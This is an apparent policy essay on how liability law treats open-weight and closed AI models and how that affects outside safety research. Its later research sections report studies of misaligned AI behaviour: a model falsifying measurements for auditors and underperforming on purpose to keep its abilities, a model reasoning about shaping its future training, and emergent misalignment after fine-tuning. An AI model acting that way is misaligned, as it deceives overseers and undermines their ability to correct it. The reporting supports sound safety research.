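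Nobel and colleagues want lawmakers to stop treating models as simply open or closed. They divide an AI system into components, including training data, code, weights, operating records and the application built on top, and argue that each can be open to a different degree. They would adjust liability law, among other areas, to fit those differences. One way to apply this would be to reduce liability for a developer that publishes its test results and training data along with its weights, because outsiders could then find faults. A host would be responsible for the files and descriptions it controls, and a business for the application it built.

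This approach would give developers a reason to disclose more than weights. But published training data gives copyright owners evidence for lawsuits, so a developer might prefer to keep the data secret and accept the higher liability. Lawmakers would also have to decide how much each component matters to safety, which researchers have not settled.

### Openness, conduct or control

The main proposals differ in what triggers the rule:

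| Law or proposal | Stage in December 2026 | Free weights | Later modifiers | What the rule turns on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Covered | Original developer stays responsible unless the change is very large | Conduct before release, above a size threshold |
| AI LEAD Act | Pending in Congress | Probably covered | Count as developers if the change is substantial | Conduct and the safety of the design |
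| AI Agent Accountability Act | Proposed | Unclear | Probably covered if they build an agent | Conduct and knowledge |
| SB 3444 (Illinois) | Introduced in February 2026, with no sign of enactment | Shielded on the same terms as closed models | Mostly too small to qualify | Conduct, above a size threshold |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from 9 December 2026 | Excluded if open source and non-commercial | Count as manufacturers if the change is substantial and the supply commercial | Commercial supply, and control over later changes |

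Only the EU directive takes openness into account, and it gives commercial developers no benefit for being open. An exemption based on openness alone would be easy to abuse, because a company could release a dangerous model under a free licence and make money from something else.

Rules based on control match duties to what each party can do. The EU directive, for example, holds a manufacturer responsible for defects that arise after release if they come from updates under its control. A closed developer keeps this responsibility for as long as the service runs, but an open developer does not keep it for copies it no longer updates. If control were the only test, a developer could escape liability by publishing the weights.

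Rules based on conduct avoid that problem, because publishing is conduct that a court can examine. They fit open weights better if they limit the developer's duties after release to things it can still do, such as warning users, correcting the files on its own page and not promoting harmful uses. The AI LEAD Act comes closest to this, but it would apply to old models and so punish developers for releases they cannot undo. A better version would apply only to weights published after the law takes effect and protect small non-commercial publishers as the law already protects food donors.

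## Would liability concentrate AI in closed labs?

The fear that liability would leave the most capable AI in a few closed companies depends on four claims:

- A developer that publishes its weights faces more liability than one that keeps them.
- The difference is big enough to change what companies release.
- Nobody replaces the publishers that withdraw.
- Companies that close their models do so because of liability and not for some other reason.

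Evidence from other industries supports the second claim fairly well. The other three claims are weaker, and the first is wrong under most of the rules courts apply today.

### Who carries more risk under each rule

The table compares an open developer, a closed developer and a host after a user has broken the law with a general model.

| Rule | Open developer | Closed developer | Host that stores weights |
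|---|---|---|---|
| Contributory copyright liability | Low unless it encourages infringement | Low unless it encourages infringement, but its continuing conduct leaves more evidence | Low, though courts disagree about hosts that ignore notices |
| Vicarious copyright liability | Very low, because it has no control and collects no fee | Higher, because it can close accounts and may profit | Low for storage, higher if it also runs models for a fee |
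| Weights that contain protected works | High, because it distributes the copies and cannot recall them | Lower, because it can delete the model, though a German court has ruled against two closed services | Low in the United States if it removes the file after a notice |
| Aiding and abetting | Low unless it helps a known criminal or publishes a tool for crime | Higher once its staff know of a particular crime | Low |
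| Negligence | Uncertain, because a jury can judge the decision to publish but victims may be unable to identify the model | Uncertain, because it has more chances to be careless but can show what it blocked | Low, because section 230 often applies |
| US product liability | Doubtful, especially without a commercial motive | Higher, because it sells access | Doubtful |
| EU Product Liability Directive | None for non-commercial open-source releases | Applies in full | Low unless it supplies the model as its own |

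A closed developer is usually the easier target for complaints about a user's conduct. An open developer is worse off if its weights contain protected works, and may also be worse off in negligence because its defence can depend on one decision.

Counting rows understates the open developer's problem, because the sums at stake differ so much. US statutory damages run from $750 to $150,000 for each infringed work, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. A developer whose model had memorised 1,000 works could owe from $750,000 to $150 million. Few models are likely to lead to damages that large, since most of those that Cooper and colleagues tested had memorised little. But a company's lawyers may worry more about the rare case that could ruin the company than about the average one.

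Under present law, an open developer can expect fewer successful claims than a closed one, but is less able to contain the damage if it loses. New legislation such as the AI LEAD Act could change that balance.

### When suppliers abandoned medical implants

The best evidence that liability can make companies withdraw comes from medical implants. In the 1980s Vitek made the leading artificial jaw joint in the United States, using a polymer from the chemical company DuPont. Surgeons then found that the joints were breaking up inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients turned to DuPont, which could afford to pay. It faced 651 lawsuits, although each joint contained about five cents' worth of its material. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

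DuPont, Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, and they gave fear of lawsuits as their main reason.

To measure the effect on inventors who needed those materials, Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared US patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because their failures could have directly discouraged inventors and patients. The two groups followed similar trends before 1990. After 1990, each narrow class of implant technology produced about 36 per cent fewer patents a year than the 1.54 the comparison predicted. Applications to the US medical regulator for new high-risk implants fell by about half. Patenting of the polymers did not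 fall, even at DuPont, because implants were a tiny part of the market for them.

In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects companies that supply raw materials or components for implants, provided that they take no part in designing, testing or making the implant and that the material is not defective. A supplier can ask a court to dismiss a claim before the expensive stages of a lawsuit. Implant patenting recovered over the next four or five years. Galasso and Luo call this evidence only suggestive, because implant makers were also finding new suppliers and offering them better insurance during those years.

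DuPont's experience is a reason not to rely too much on the table. The law protected suppliers of sound components, and DuPont won every trial. It still withdrew, because defending itself cost far more than the business was worth. An open developer may likewise have a good defense against most claims and still decide that free downloads do not justify the legal bills.

The study is a limited guide to AI policy because it counts inventions and does not measure whether patients were better off overall. Some of the missing devices might have injured people, and Galasso and Luo's estimate of the lost benefit, $4.1 billion a year or more, does not fully count the injuries avoided. They also report that two earlier large-sample studies found the opposite effect. In one, companies with higher liability costs spent more on research, and in the other, medical-device patenting fell in states that reduced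 doctors' malpractice liability. Liability can encourage companies to invent safer products, so its effect on innovation depends on the industry.

According to Galasso and Luo, the harmful effect is most likely where a large company supplies many markets, its customers are small enough to go bankrupt, and the harm is too unpredictable to cover in a contract. They name AI as a field where this might happen. The comparison with open weights is close, with the original developer in DuPont's position and a fine-tuner in Vitek's.

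Lawsuits against the makers of finished devices had a narrower effect. Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that when leading device companies were sued, they and their competitors introduced fewer new products in the categories that attracted the lawsuits. They found no such decline in other categories and no slowdown in patenting. By analogy, suits over a particular AI product would do less damage to open models than suits against whoever trained the weights.

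### What the models predict for developers and fine-tuners

Galasso and Luo explain the suppliers' withdrawal with a simple model. A supplier sells the same material to one risky market and to many safe ones. Making it costs nothing, and the most that any customer in the risky market will pay is 1. If each unit sold there brings an expected legal cost of l, the supplier's profit from that market at price p is

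(p − l) × (1 − p)

where 1 − p is the number of units it sells. Profit is highest when p = (1 + l) / 2, so the supplier raises its price by half of any increase in legal costs. Fewer customers can then afford the material. When l reaches 1, no price covers the risk and the supplier leaves the market. It hardly suffers, because its other markets still pay. Most of the cost falls on the inventors who needed the material.

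An open developer is more likely than this supplier to withdraw, for two reasons. It charges nothing, so it has no price to raise. It also cannot refuse only the risky customers, because anyone can download a published file. Suppose releasing a model would bring an open developer $8 million in reputation and extra sales of other products, but one of the model's twenty uses would bring $10 million in expected legal costs. A closed developer could block that use and keep most of its income. The open developer would have to cancel the release, so people with the other nineteen uses would lose the model too.

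The same reasoning is less alarming if victims can rarely trace harm to a downloaded model, because l then stays small. This difficulty is bad for victims, but it protects open developers and so weakens the case that liability will drive open models out.

Economists have also studied who should pay when a bankrupt customer cannot cover the harm it caused. In research that Galasso and Luo summarise, the best rule is sometimes to make the manufacturer pay the rest. Putting all the liability on customers may work better when they differ from one another or know things that the manufacturer does not. Fine-tuners fit that description well, since they alone know what they changed. But Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, who modelled AI safety rules in 2025, found that a weak standard imposed only on the company adapting a general model can make the finished product less safe, so excusing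 the original developer completely can reduce safety.

### File sharing, cloud computing and vaccines

Evidence from copyright is closer to AI in subject but weaker in method. For *Copyright and innovation*, Carrier (2012) interviewed 31 company founders, executives and investors who had worked in digital music at the time of the Napster ruling or later. He concluded that venture capital for digital music fell significantly after Napster lost. Some interviewees thought the court had been right to rule against Napster but wrong to demand that it block every infringing file. They also said executives and investors feared being personally liable.

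Steven Marks, the record industry's chief lawyer, rejected this account in *Debunking the “Stifling Innovation” Myth*, objecting that the evidence was anonymous. He also pointed out that venture capitalists put 4.6 per cent of their money into media and entertainment before *Grokster* and 7.1 per cent afterwards, and that more than 500 licensed music services existed by 2013. In *Copyright and Innovation*, Carrier (2013) answered the objection about anonymity by saying that he had sent every quotation to the person who gave it. Twenty-eight of the 31 people confirmed their quotations or suggested small changes, and the law review checked the rest against recordings.

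Neither side's evidence settles the question. The people Carrier interviewed had reasons to blame the courts for failed businesses, and interviews cannot show what investors would otherwise have done. Marks's figures cover all media and entertainment, so investment in licensed services could have grown while investment in unlicensed ones disappeared.

Lerner and Rafert (2015), in *Lost in the Clouds*, made a better comparison. The television company Cablevision planned to let customers record programmes on its own servers instead of on a machine at home. In 2008 a federal appeals court in New York held that this did not infringe the broadcasters' copyright, which reassured investors in other companies that store customers' files. Courts in France and Germany ruled against similar services. Lerner and Rafert estimated that these decisions together brought American cloud computing companies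 an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion of venture capital over two and a half years, compared with investment in Europe. In France and Germany, investment in such companies fell relative to the rest of the EU.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, said when it presented the results that it had commissioned the study. Harvard Business School also contributed money. The funding is a reason for caution but does not make the result wrong. A bigger problem is that American cloud computing was growing quickly for other reasons in those years, though the increase was largest in the regions and sectors that the ruling affected most. Lerner and Rafert also acknowledge that they did not measure the effect on new creative works, so they cannot say whether the ruling was good for society.

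Both studies concern online services, which resemble closed models more than published weights. If their findings apply to AI, the companies that gain most from a lenient copyright rule are those that run services for their customers. *Cox* may therefore attract investment to closed AI companies, in which case less liability would increase concentration.

Vaccines are the best-known example of companies leaving a market because of lawsuits. Between 1978 and 1981, plaintiffs filed nine product liability suits against makers of the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. By the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year, and two of the three American makers withdrew. Manning (1996) estimated that the change in liability left about a million fewer children properly immunised by 1985.

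Congress responded with a 1986 law that the U.S. Supreme Court (2011) described as an exchange, in which manufacturers pay for a fund that compensates people injured by vaccines and in return avoid most lawsuits. The proposed shields would protect AI developers without such a fund.

Lawsuits were not the only reason vaccine makers left the market, though. In *Vaccine Supply*, Danzon and Pereira (2011) counted 26 licensed manufacturers in the United States in 1967 and only 12 in 2002, long after the law had taken effect. They found that a maker was more likely to leave when it had more competitors, because factories are expensive and price competition leaves room for only one or a few suppliers. Exits became more common after the mid-1960s, but safety regulation and liability became stricter and government purchasing grew at about the same time, and Danzon and Pereira could not separate their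 effects. The market for advanced AI models also has very high fixed costs, so it might become concentrated whatever the liability rules are.

### Companies with little to lose

Liability deters a company only up to the value of its assets. If a release has a 5 per cent chance of causing $100 million in damage, a rich developer that expects to pay in full should count that risk as a $5 million cost. A start-up with $2 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $100,000. The start-up may therefore publish a model that the rich developer would hold back, even if the harm would be the same.

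Liability would mainly discourage open developers with money, such as Meta, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. Hobbyists and small companies would have less reason to stop, but they mostly alter models that a richer company paid to train. They could carry on for a while with the weights already in circulation, which would fall further behind as closed models improved.

Small companies can't entirely ignore liability, because plaintiffs may sue their investors, who may be richer. Record companies sued Napster's investors, arguing that the investors had effectively controlled the company. The investors settled in 2006 and 2007 for an estimated nine-figure total, according to Lerner and Rafert. Investors in an open developer might fear similar suits, especially if they sat on its board when it decided to publish a model's weights.

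Insurance could spread the risk, but large companies are better placed to do without it. The law professor Eugene Volokh made this argument about false statements by chatbots in The Volokh Conspiracy's *“Large Libel Models” Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*. He wrote that AI companies may be unable to buy liability insurance, and that the richest could pay claims themselves but new competitors might not be able to. He added that critics have raised the same objection to liability in many other industries, and that the law has usually allowed the claims anyway, on the view that innovators should not make injured people bear the cost.

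Insurers have become more careful since Volokh wrote. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Open developers probably have a harder time negotiating coverage, because an insurer can require a closed developer to keep its filters on and close suspicious accounts, but it cannot impose conditions on people who have already downloaded a model.

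Business customers can also push the market towards closed models. Many closed developers indemnify customers who are sued over a model's output, though Reed Smith notes that the customer usually has to leave the filters on. A company that fine-tunes an open model typically gets no such protection and may accidentally disable the model's copyright filters. A cautious company might therefore choose a closed model even if an open one were cheaper and just as good.

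Open models can also come with such promises. IBM, for example, covers customers who use its open Granite models through its paid service. But a promise to pay is only useful if the company has the money, so this solution again favours large firms. A university or a small start-up could publish a better model and still lose business customers to a competitor that could afford to defend them in court.

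### Who would publish instead

If American companies stopped publishing weights, others would continue. Several of the strongest open models now come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face estimated in late 2025 that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 per cent of downloads of new open models over the previous year, slightly more than American developers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported in October 2026 that, according to researchers, China's embrace of open weights is narrowing the gap between Chinese and American AI abilities.

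Open models trail closed ones by about three months to just under a year, according to estimates that compare the best open models from any country with the best closed ones. The gap would probably be wider without Chinese open models, because American companies keep most of their strongest models closed.

A US court may have no power over a foreign developer, because it can hear a claim only if the defendant has a sufficient connection with the place where it is sued. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that New Jersey courts could not hear an injured worker's claim against a British manufacturer whose American distributor had sold a machine there. Federal claims such as copyright are easier to bring, because a federal court can sometimes consider the defendant's links with the whole country. Disney's case against MiniMax is going ahead in California, but MiniMax advertised its video service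 to Americans. A developer that only uploads a free file to a public site has done much less to enter the American market.

Collecting damages from a Chinese company would be harder still. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments. Chinese courts have enforced a few American commercial judgments since 2017, but they can refuse to enforce punitive damages. A US court might be able to seize a Chinese company's income from American subscribers, but a company that only gives away weights may have no assets in the United States. American liability would therefore put more pressure on a Chinese company's paid service than on its free models.

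Medical implants provide some evidence of how supplier liability affects competition. Suppliers without significant assets or sales in the United States had less to fear from lawsuits by American patients, and foreign implant makers had better access to those suppliers. Galasso and Luo found that patenting by American companies fell significantly relative to patenting by foreign ones. They found no measurable fall in a separate set of British patents held by foreign applicants. American liability for open weights could similarly move the supply of free models abroad without reducing it much.

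With the developer out of reach, plaintiffs would look for another defendant, as Vitek's patients did. Hugging Face could be a target because it is an American company and nearly everyone who uses open models depends on it. It has strong defences, so it is unlikely to pay large damages for what others upload. The greater risk is that it removes files to avoid disputes. Determined users could still get them elsewhere, such as from Alibaba's ModelScope, but many people would not look.

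American businesses that build products on foreign weights make better targets for lawsuits, because they chose the model and earn money from the product. The licence typically gives them no claim against the developer, and suing in China would rarely be worth the trouble. Liability would therefore discourage the users who make open models commercially important. A hobbyist could still run Kimi K3 at home, but a hospital or bank might pay an American developer for a closed model instead.

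Governments could also block foreign replacements, and US officials have reportedly considered restricting Chinese models. In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert argues that a government should block a release only if doing so would meaningfully reduce the danger, not just move access to another country. He also warns that rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy could protect them from competition without making anyone safer. He has reason to fear strict liability for American publishers combined with a ban on Chinese models. Together, they would leave American businesses with few alternatives to the closed companies, whereas either measure alone would leave more.

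### Why companies close their models

Meta is the most important test of whether liability makes companies keep their models closed. For several years it published the leading American open-weight models. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Meta could afford to give Llama away because it did not make its money by selling access to models. In July 2025 he wrote that more advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. The company has since kept its most capable models closed.

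The timing does not suggest that fear of lawsuits drove the change, because Meta's legal position as an open developer was mostly improving while it moved towards closed models. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Meta won its main copyright case over training on books in June 2025, and *Cox* made it much harder to hold companies liable for their users' infringement in March 2026.

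One legal risk grew in 2025, when researchers found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter*, and this may have concerned Meta. But if memorisation were Meta's main reason for closing its models, it could have tried removing repeated books from its training data, a much smaller change than abandoning its open-weight strategy.

Commercial reasons explain companies' decisions to keep models closed better than liability does. Training an advanced model has become extremely expensive, and a company that publishes one lets competitors use it for free. Alibaba has little to fear from American courts, yet in 2025 it published many smaller models and offered Qwen3-Max, its largest at the time, only through its own services. This is consistent with wanting developers to adopt its models and business customers to pay for the best one.

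OpenAI moved in the opposite direction by publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, while newspapers and authors were suing it for copyright infringement. A few months earlier, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 for free, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models. Competition from R1 apparently influenced OpenAI's decision more than the lawsuits did.

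Regulation affects what companies publish, but it has not always made them close a model everywhere. In 2024 Meta kept Llama models that can interpret images out of the EU, blaming unpredictable European rules. It published them elsewhere under a licence that gave no rights to companies and individuals based in the EU. Its dispute was mainly about privacy law, not liability. An American developer would find it harder to avoid US liability for harm this way, because it would lose most of the benefit of the release by excluding its home country.

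Companies also have security reasons to hold back their strongest models. In 2026 Anthropic at first limited even paid access to one of its models. A developer that believes its model could help someone attack a power grid has reason to keep the weights private even without the threat of a lawsuit. Liability might add to that caution, but it would be hard to distinguish its effect from that of security concerns.

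Companies also rarely announce that legal advice stopped a release, so public statements probably understate the role of liability. Liability is most likely to change a decision when the commercial case for release is already marginal. A mid-sized American company that gives away weights to attract customers has assets to lose, little income from the release and no claim to the protection that non-commercial publishers may have. If the AI LEAD Act became law, such a company would have more reason to stop publishing than Meta, which has already closed its best models, or a university, which has no commercial service to offer instead.

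## Access for outside safety research

Meta's retreat from open weights, whatever its cause, also put its newest models out of reach of AI safety researchers outside the big companies. University groups, non-profit organisations and independent researchers do much of that work. How much they lose when a developer closes its models depends on what they need to see and whether the developer will still show it to them.

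### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) compares what researchers can learn at different levels of access. With black-box access, a researcher can only send the model prompts and read its answers. White-box access also lets the researcher inspect the model's weights and internal calculations and fine-tune it.

Casper and colleagues see several weaknesses in black-box testing. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so testers have to guess which ones matter and may miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. They cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. A developer that knows the tests can also adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. With the weights, a researcher can compute which changes to a prompt are most likely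 to defeat the model's refusals, and can fine-tune the model to reveal harmful abilities it does not normally show.

Black-box access is enough for some purposes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that the results match how the system behaves in practice. It also carries fewer risks than deeper access. A researcher testing a company's whole service, including its filters, has to use the service, because the weights would not show what customers receive.

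Between the two lies an arrangement in which researchers run any analysis they like on a model but cannot copy its weights.

| Research | Ordinary customer access | Full analysis without copying the weights | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing how a model behaves | Yes | Yes | Yes, but without the filters of the developer's own service |
| Studying its internals | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning experiments | Only the kinds the provider sells | Yes | Yes, with suitable hardware |
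| Testing safeguards | Partly, and the terms of use may forbid it | Yes | Yes, for safeguards trained into the model |
| Exact replication | Until the provider retires the version | While the access lasts | Indefinitely |
| Following a model through training | No | Only if the developer shares intermediate versions | Only if the developer publishes them |

Few developers publish intermediate versions of their models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes them for its OLMo models, along with the training data.

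### How much research uses open models

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) examined which models safety researchers had studied in 66 papers, drawn from the work of five AI laboratories and papers that cited it. Thirty-two papers studied a model built by the researchers' own organisation, 22 used open models, six used an API and six used a combination. None of the 44 papers on alignment (making models behave as people intend) or interpretability (explaining their internal workings) relied on an API alone. Of the 18 academic papers, ten used open models and only one used a model built in-house. The sample began with company papers, so it probably understates how much outsiders depend on open models.

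They also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all based at universities, said they chose projects largely according to the access they had. Eight complained that providers revealed too little about their models. One author had explained a model's behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it on human feedback, and learned after publication that the developer had not.

Newer counts cover AI research in general. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 42,019 papers on language processing published since 2023. Just over half used an open-weight model, and nearly half used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) covered every scientific field. Among papers published in the first half of 2026, 87.2 per cent of the papers that used several model families included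 an open one, compared with 44 per cent of the papers that used only one family. The higher figure may be the better guide to safety research, because safety tests often compare models, but a paper can include an open model for comparison without depending on it.

Dong and colleagues give stronger evidence on replication. They found that a third of the papers that used the three companies' closed models had used at least one version that its provider has since shut down. For 1,348 papers, every such version has been shut down, so nobody can rerun those experiments through an official service. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its released models for as long as the company exists, but that alone does not let outsiders run them.

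### Findings that depended on the weights

The study that found memorized text from *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B relied on token probabilities, which the researchers could calculate because they had the weights. In the later study of closed models, researchers could only prompt for the book's text and examine the output. When GPT-4.1 stopped producing the text early on, they could not tell whether the model lacked the rest or a refusal blocked it.

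In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code, for example by saying that AI should enslave people. This fault is called emergent misalignment. The researchers did not need the weights to discover it, but they could not see through the API what had changed inside the model.

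A few months later, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues produced the same fault in an open-weight Qwen model. They recorded its internal activity during malicious and harmless answers and calculated the average difference. Removing that difference from the model's activity largely stopped the malicious answers, even in versions trained on other harmful examples, and adding it to the original model produced them. OpenAI's staff found a comparable pattern inside GPT-4o, but outsiders could not repeat that experiment.

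In October 2026, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model sometimes reasoned, unprompted, about how its answers might shape later models through training. A model with bad goals could use such reasoning to behave well during training and keep those goals, but in the examples the researchers found, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it took to be its developer's.

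Højmark and Newman noticed this while reading transcripts of standard behavioural tests, which requires the full text of the model's reasoning but not its weights. Closed providers could allow the same discovery, though OpenAI and Anthropic have generally shown customers only a summary of the reasoning. Open release still helps, because other researchers can rerun the tests on the same version. But Højmark and Newman want such behaviour studied throughout training, and researchers cannot tell from the final weights what happened during training.

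Open release also let two organisations assess GLM-5.3's hacking ability without needing Zhipu's permission. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, published its assessment on 17 September 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's assessment, followed twelve days later. Anthropic sells competing closed models, so its criticism of an open one is worth checking independently, which anyone with suitable hardware can do.

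### What closed developers offer instead

Closed developers give outside researchers access in several ways. The most widely available is free or discounted use of the ordinary API, which OpenAI offers through its researcher access programme. This lowers the cost of testing a model's behaviour but does not give researchers access to its internals.

Specialist evaluators may see a model before the public does. Apollo Research tested GPT-5 for its system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the model. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the model sometimes gave auditors falsified measurements and sometimes performed badly on purpose so that nobody would remove its abilities. It deceived less often than OpenAI's earlier o3. Apollo also published its own longer analysis, so this kind of access can lead evaluators to find and publish unwelcome results.

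In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, co-written with staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, introduced a way to measure which pressures during training make a trait more common. By then Apollo had also announced a pilot with OpenAI towards embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators work inside the company. Those evaluators could learn more about training than they would from published weights.

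Government institutes are another route to access. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute that later became CAISI access to major new models before and after release. Its staff can run their own tests, but the agreements do not give university researchers access.

Developers often grant vetted access for purposes other than studying the model itself. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected defenders of critical software early use of its model Claude Mythos Preview to examine software, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

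In the voluntary programmes, the company chooses who takes part and for how long. A contract may require confidentiality or let the company review findings before publication. Participants usually cannot see the weights or the full training data. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends stable model versions and a programme run by an independent intermediary, so that the developer would no longer choose the researchers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, focuses more on theft and tampering. It recommends time-limited access and a matrix for weighing each kind of access against its security risks.

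### Legal risks for researchers

Testing a safeguard usually means trying to get past it, which many providers' terms of use forbid. The provider can close the researcher's account, and a researcher who has built a long study around one model may lose the work. Midjourney suspended the artist Reid Southen's accounts after he showed in late 2023 that its image generator could reproduce scenes from well-known films.

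Researchers are less likely to be sued than to have their accounts banned, but the threat of a lawsuit can discourage those without a legal department. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research. That policy does not stop companies from suing, and because it addresses research into security flaws, it may not cover tests for bias or harmful advice.

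In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, then a doctoral student at MIT, and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for outside researchers. Companies would promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find, and not to close their accounts. To protect accounts, companies might let universities vouch for researchers or offer an independent appeal. More than 100 researchers signed a letter supporting the idea. Several companies already made similar promises to people who reported ordinary security holes, but these did not always cover research into a model's behaviour.

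In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI safety testing from the ban on breaking digital locks. It reasoned that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

The European Union came closer to the proposal in its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, unless a similarly safe model is already available for study. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally not to delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. But the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. The companies also set the criteria for choosing evaluators,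 so a student with an ordinary account cannot count on this protection.

A researcher studying downloaded weights has no account that the developer can suspend, and the developer cannot see the experiments. The licence and criminal law still apply. In the United States, for example, a researcher may commit a crime by making an image model produce child sexual abuse material to prove that it can, whether the model is open or closed.

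### When a researcher publishes an altered model

A researcher who uploads altered weights becomes a distributor, even if the purpose is purely scientific. US law has no general exemption for research. Publishing a paper about the experiment does not make the researcher a distributor, because the paper gives readers findings rather than a working model.

If Soligo and Turner's group uploaded its malicious Qwen model so that others could check the results, the fact that it does not want anyone to commit a crime would be a strong answer to claims of inducement or aiding and abetting. A negligence claim would depend on what the altered model can do. If it only gives nasty answers that criminals don't need, publishing it is unlikely to be careless. If the group had instead fine-tuned a capable model to give detailed help with biological weapons, a careful researcher would report the test results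 and keep the weights private.

The group can lower its risk with little effort by publishing only a small file of changes and using Hugging Face's option to approve each person who asks to download it. A free, non-commercial upload should fall outside the EU's product liability directive, though the AI LEAD Act might still treat the group as a developer. Even if a claim would probably fail, a university's lawyers might tell the group not to upload the file.

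### Whether research could do without new open models

Supporters of closed models can reply that open ones lag by months, so studying them reveals little about the systems that matter most. In 2023, seven of the 12 researchers whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed mentioned abilities that appear only in larger models, and one thought that even the best downloadable models were barely good enough for some projects. The lag now matters less for some purposes. By September 2026, GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, about five months after Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could. Research on GLM-5.3 came too late to warn anyone about the first model with this ability, but it can still help people understand and defend against it.

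Cost is another limit besides the lag, since few researchers can afford to run the largest open models. Dong and colleagues found that the open models used in papers had a median size of about 8 billion weights, while the largest have hundreds of billions or more. Those small models will remain available however liability rules change, so research on them would continue, but it would gradually describe an older generation of AI.

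New open models would also keep arriving from abroad. In 2026, Chinese families accounted for 60.5 per cent of open-weight use in the papers that Dunivin classed as using a single family. Llama's share of papers using several families fell from 58.7 per cent in 2024 to 41.3 per cent in 2026. American liability would therefore be more likely to make researchers depend on Chinese developers than to leave them without models, unless the government also blocked Chinese releases.

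Vetted access to weights is a stronger reply. According to Casper and colleagues, it could let researchers do everything that white-box access permits except copy the model. Bucknall and Trager proposed research APIs along these lines, with stable versions, fine-tuning and clear information about each model. Some researchers would benefit more from this kind of access to one company's best model than from another company's release of a weaker model.

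Such a programme would be hard to extend to everyone. Roughly 22,500 language-processing papers published since 2023 used an open-weight model, and no company is likely to vet that many projects. A greater difficulty is that the company would choose which projects to allow. The researchers who found that Llama had memorised whole novels did not need Meta's permission. A company in Meta's position would have had good reason to refuse it, because authors suing Meta could use the finding. An independent body could make these decisions instead, but it would need the power to overrule the company, which voluntary programmes do not provide.

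Safety research as a whole could therefore withstand the loss of new open models. Tests of behaviour would continue, and a few trusted groups might get more access than they have now. Interpretability researchers outside those groups would lose the most, along with anyone investigating problems that a developer would prefer not to know about.

### Liability and the search for risks inside companies

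Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages companies from looking for risks and disclosing them applies to closed developers too. He finds this especially disturbing because society relies heavily on developers to discover those risks. He thinks no change to the liability rules would adequately solve the problem.

If an invited evaluator reports that a model helps people attack hospitals, victims' lawyers could use the report against the developer, so a cautious legal department might narrow the evaluators' task or require confidentiality. Højmark and Newman urge developers that find reasoning like GLM-5.3's during training to disclose it publicly, but a company that did so would create evidence against itself.

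Liability also gives companies a reason to test, since skipping tests that competitors run counts against them. If a closed developer improves its filters after an accident, US courts generally do not let a plaintiff use that repair as proof of negligence. The rule does not cover an earlier report that showed the filters were weak.

Aviation law offers a partial remedy. US law bars plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in damages suits, so investigators can state a probable cause without deciding who pays. Congress could protect reports to an AI testing body in the same way while still letting victims obtain the underlying facts. That might make companies more willing to share what they find, but it would do little about risks they chose not to investigate. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulation before harm occurs, with government bodies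 or neutral experts empowered to check that developers are investigating risks properly.

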